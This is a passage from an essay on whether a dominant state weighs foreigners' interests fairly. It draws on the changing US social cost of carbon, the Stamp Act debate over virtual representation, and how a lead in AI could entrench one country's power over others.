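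The EPA also changed the discount rates, which reduce the value of future damage for each year before it happens. According to the IPCC's summary, $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth $370 today at a rate of 1% and $7.60 at 5%. The agencies had used 2.5%, 3% and 5%, and now used 3% and 7%. At 7%, the domestic figure could be as low as $1 a ton. The Institute for Policy Integrity, which opposed both changes, calculated that together they left out about 98% of the damage. Leaving out foreigners accounts for the fall from $50 to $7, and the higher rate for most of the rest. Only the exclusion of foreigners is good evidence of how a state treats them, since a high discount rate shrinks the losses of future Americans too.

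In January 2021 President Biden issued an order that, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), undid his predecessor's environmental rollbacks. The EPA went back to counting damage worldwide, and in a 2022 draft it proposed lower discount rates than any earlier administration had used. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of officials again. That May his acting regulatory chief, Jeffrey Clark (2025), told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* that they would have to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Chemnick (2025) reports in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that this ended the use of a $190-a-ton figure.

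| Period | Whose damage officials counted | Discount rates | Cost of a ton emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2017 | Everyone's | 2.5%, 3% and 5% | $50 at 3% |
| 2017 to 2021 | Only damage in the US | 3% and 7% | $7 at 3%, as little as $1 at 7% |
| EPA draft of 2022 | Everyone's | 1.5%, 2% and 2.5% | $120 at 2.5%, $340 at 1.5% |
| Since May 2025 | Only damage in the US, unless the law requires more | Seldom needed | Usually no figure |

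These changes could easily decide a policy. A regulation that costs $20 for each ton it prevents is worth having if officials count the $50 of damage a ton does worldwide, but not if they count only the $7 it does at home.

Even the Biden-era figures didn't count everyone equally. Fraas and colleagues point out that the EPA's draft valued lives in proportion to national income, so a death in a country with a tenth of American income counted a tenth as much as an American death. The draft included damage in every country, but its method was much like the one India had rejected in 1995.

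### Do states favour themselves?

American officials counted climate damage in other countries for about eleven of the years since 2010, even though this justified regulations whose costs fell on Americans and whose climate benefits went mostly to foreigners. This is good evidence against the strong conclusion, because it shows that a powerful state can choose a measure that goes against its short-term interest and keep using it for years.

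The same history supports the weak conclusion. A ton of American carbon did roughly the same harm in Bangladesh before and after each of these elections, but the official weight of that harm went from full to nothing, back to full, and back to nothing. Nobody in Bangladesh could vote in those elections or appeal the results. By the test given earlier, the weight restated the power of whoever won the presidency.

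Self-interest also explains some of the generosity. The officials counted damage everywhere partly because the United States needed other countries to cut their emissions. Kingdon and Rennert, of the research organisation Resources for the Future, criticised the domestic figure for ignoring reciprocity by other countries. If foreigners count harm to Americans because Americans count harm to them, both can gain. This is a good reason to count harm to foreigners, but it would be weaker for a state that no longer needed their cooperation.

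A better version of the third premise is that governments choose measures that suit the policies they already want, because "states favour themselves" also oversimplifies what happened after 2025. In February 2026 the EPA repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and claimed that households and businesses would gain as much as $1 trillion. According to Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, the agency's analysis left out the cost of emissions altogether, so it ignored the $7 of harm to Americans as well as the $43 of harm to everyone else. Foreigners benefit when a government wants to cut emissions, but they can't rely on that.

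Fraas and colleagues argue that officials who use only the global figure must be indifferent between helping Americans and helping people elsewhere, and that American voters and taxpayers have a right to know what a policy does for them. They recommend publishing both a domestic and a global figure, partly because this might reduce the swings from one administration to the next. Publishing both seems right for a government that reports to its own citizens. The domestic figure is misleading only if someone presents it as a measure of what everyone has at stake.

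### Parliament and the colonists

A much older case tests the second premise, about the lack of appeal. In 1765 the British Parliament imposed a stamp tax on the American colonies, which elected none of its members. *The Regulations Lately Made*, a pamphlet of that year by the Treasury official Thomas Whately, defends the tax by claiming that the colonists were represented anyway. Whately wrote that nine-tenths of Britons didn't vote either, and that the large towns of Manchester and Birmingham chose no members. He argued that every member still had a duty to the whole nation, so Parliament "virtually" represented all British subjects, including those in America.

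Whately was in effect asking the colonists to trust Parliament to weigh their stakes fairly. The Maryland lawyer Daniel Dulany, in *Considerations on the Propriety of Imposing Taxes in the British Colonies*, explained why they shouldn't. In Britain, a tax that hurt people without votes also hurt voters and members of Parliament, who had to pay it too and were often their neighbours, friends or relations. But a tax on America might not affect a single voter in England, and it could even be popular there because it might spare the British some taxes of their own. Dulany granted that harm to the colonies would eventually hurt Britain, but he thought few voters would follow the long chain of reasoning needed to see this.

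Dulany's argument implies that people without votes are safe to the extent that voters would suffer the same loss. American voters bear about $7 of every $50 of damage from their country's carbon, so their self-interest protects foreigners a little, but it would justify spending only $7 to prevent the $50. With AI, how much voters' self-interest protects foreigners depends on the decision. A faulty model that disrupted banks everywhere would anger the dominant state's citizens, and their votes would help protect foreigners. Withdrawing a model from foreign hospitals to free computing power would benefit those citizens, so their votes would give the patients no protection.

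Dulany wrote that he was discussing propriety, not power, and he was willing to recommend obeying the tax while it lasted. He expected that if Britain and the colonies disagreed about a trade duty and it was doubtful who was right, "the determination will be on the side of power". In 1766, after protests and a boycott of British goods, Parliament repealed the tax but insisted that it had been free to refuse. *The Declaratory Act* asserted Parliament's power to bind the colonies "in all cases whatsoever" and declared void any colonial vote that denied this.

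This closely fits the weak conclusion. It also shows that a state may be wrong about how dominant it is. Seventeen years later, after a war in which France helped the colonists, Britain recognised their independence. No court had ever overruled Parliament, but the colonists could still resort to force outside the law.

### What AI could add

People might not have such a last resort against a state with a large enough lead in AI. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay from the research organisation Forethought, explores whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive advantage over all others through economic growth alone. That country wouldn't need to attack anyone, so there might be no single moment when other countries would decide to resist.

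Nobody knows whether a lead would last. The research organisation RAND describes two views. One is that rivals invest and imitate until the early advantage disappears, as has usually happened with new technologies. The other is that AI as capable as people might let the leader make its lead permanent. If the first view is right, the second premise would hold only for a while, and a leader that expected to lose its lead would have a selfish reason to treat foreigners well.

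Rapid growth in one country would also distort any measure of stakes based on what people can pay. Suppose people upstream are 15 times as rich as people downstream, and the assessor values losses in proportion to income. Each downstream vote shrinks from 3 to 0.2, and the dam passes by 60 to 8. If upstream incomes then grow tenfold while downstream incomes stand still, the dam passes by 60 to less than 1, even though nobody has cheated or changed the formula. This is probably the clearest way a measurement could restate a dominant state's power, and officials could defend the method as standard economics.

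A dominant state could also control the models that measure stakes, and how a model trades off lives can depend on how its owner trains it. In 1995 a small pressure group in London could work out its own estimates and embarrass the economists. A foreign government would find it much harder to check a figure that a model had produced from millions of people's medical and financial records if the state kept both the model and the records secret. AI could help the critics too, since a small government with a capable model could redo work that once took a team of economists, though it would still need the data.

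The state could also shrink people's stakes by choosing which options to offer. If it offered a foreign health service two contracts that both let the state withdraw the model at a week's notice, the patients would have nothing at stake in the choice between them.

As other countries came to depend on one country's AI, their people would be owed more votes but would be less able to insist on them. The more a hospital relies on a model, the more its patients stand to lose, and the more votes they should have under the proportionality principle. But in *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), Christiano points out that whoever has less at stake in bargaining usually has more power, because they can more easily do without an agreement. He finds the same puzzle in Marx's account of workers, who need a wage to live, and employers, who can wait.

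### What people abroad can claim now

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes the US administration as laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance", partly by exporting technology. Exports can benefit buyers, and a badly treated customer can sometimes switch sellers. But customers have no say in the seller's other decisions, and someone who loses her job to an exported system may not even be a customer.

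It is hard to find a current US commitment on AI that lets people abroad challenge a decision or requires officials to count those people's losses. An executive promise might not help them much. Clark's memo on carbon ends with a common clause stating that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. He also tells agencies to ask the Justice Department about options for not following appeals court rulings that require them to put a value on emissions. The United States also voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, although the panel can only publish reports.

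The American AI company Anthropic argues for a future in which democracies set the rules and norms for AI. In the alternative it describes, authoritarian governments set them and the best models make repression easier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in an American lead, but many people in other countries might well share its preference. A state with elections, courts and a free press is more likely to hear about its mistakes. But elections make a government answerable to its voters, and foreigners don't vote in them. The Parliament that taxed the colonists also had voters, and Dulany objected that they had no reason to care how the colonists were taxed.

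### When a low weight is better than none

Someone could accept all this and still think foreigners should take whatever votes they can get. Without votes, downstream residents across a border would need 31 of the 60 upstream residents on their side. With half a vote each, a sixth of what they deserve, they would need only 21. Similarly, if officials counted foreign damage from carbon at a fifth of its value, they would put the total damage at about $15.60 a ton, and a regulation that cost $12 a ton would pass instead of failing.

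This is a good reply, but a low weight can also hurt the people it is given to. Whately used virtual representation to argue that the colonists were bound by the consent of a Parliament they hadn't elected. A dominant state could likewise tell foreigners that they had taken part in the vote and should accept the result. The governments that met in Geneva blocked a low value for their citizens' lives, even though the alternative was to leave those lives out, perhaps because an official figure would have been harder to dispute later than a gap. People are probably better off with a biased weight than with none if it can change some results and they can accept it without giving up their right to object.

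### What would bind the state

Foreign governments might try to negotiate the weights. Christiano's standard of fair negotiation would give the average Bangladeshi more say than the average American in a climate agreement between their countries. He measures each side's stake largely by how badly it would fare without an agreement. He suggests estimating a country's stake by roughly adding up the stakes of its people, though he admits that he has no full theory of how to do this.

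But power also depends on what happens if there is no agreement. In the valley, the dam would benefit the upstream country by 60 units in total and harm the downstream country by 120. Suppose the two countries can pay each other.

- If the upstream country may build without permission, the downstream country has to pay it at least 60 to stop.
- If the upstream country needs permission, it would have to offer at least 120, which is more than the dam is worth, so it gives up.

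The river survives in both cases, but in the first the people downstream pay for something they already had. If they can't afford to pay, the upstream country builds the dam. Negotiation can therefore lead to the right decision while who pays still reflects who has power. A negotiation over voting weights would have the same problem, since the upstream country has no reason to agree to three votes for each neighbour unless it gets something in return.

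One of the remedies Christiano discusses for workers who bargain with richer employers is a union. Governments could similarly agree to bargain with a dominant state only as a group. This would work only if they had something to withhold. They may now, because the most advanced AI chips come largely from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines, but a state far enough ahead might learn to do without these suppliers.

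A treaty would help if the state stood to lose something by breaking it. Fraas and colleagues note that the Paris climate agreement of 2015 set no binding limits on emissions and that most countries were failing to meet their commitments. A treaty can also protect the strongest party. The IMF's treaty, for example, lets the United States block changes to how many votes each member has.

Outside audits are easier to arrange but weaker. In August 2026, six months after the repeal of the vehicle standards, Resources for the Future published a recalculation of the repeal's effects that included the damage from emissions and the full savings on fuel. It found that the repeal would cost society at least $700 billion by 2050 and that the EPA had overstated the benefits by almost $2 trillion. Anyone can now see what the agency left out, but the agency doesn't have to correct its figures. An auditor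 who could suspend a decision until the state corrected its figures would have real power, much as governments had over the IPCC's summary.

The best evidence that any of these arrangements worked would be a state complying after foreigners' weights made it lose a vote it cared about. One such loss wouldn't prove much, since a state can accept losing on small matters for the sake of appearances. The evidence would be stronger if the state's leaders had campaigned on the issue, and if the weights survived a change of government. The American figure for the social cost of carbon did not survive the changes of government in 2017, 2021 and 2025.

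Outsiders could also look at whether the measurements shift to suit the state. If the upstream assessor counts a lost day's fishing at 3 units when she allocates boat licences and at 1.4 when her government wants a dam, she is probably not making an honest mistake. To make such cheating harder, the state could agree on a formula before anyone knew which decisions it would apply to, and let a foreign body correct the figures. An observer could then check whether officials used the corrected figures in cases where the corrections changed the result.

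The state would be even more convincing if it gave up something it couldn't easily take back. For example, it could place the computers that run the hospitals' model in the patients' countries, under those countries' control. Then it couldn't simply switch the model off if it later rejected the patients' votes. But the state would no longer be dominant on that question, because it would have given away the power to decide alone.
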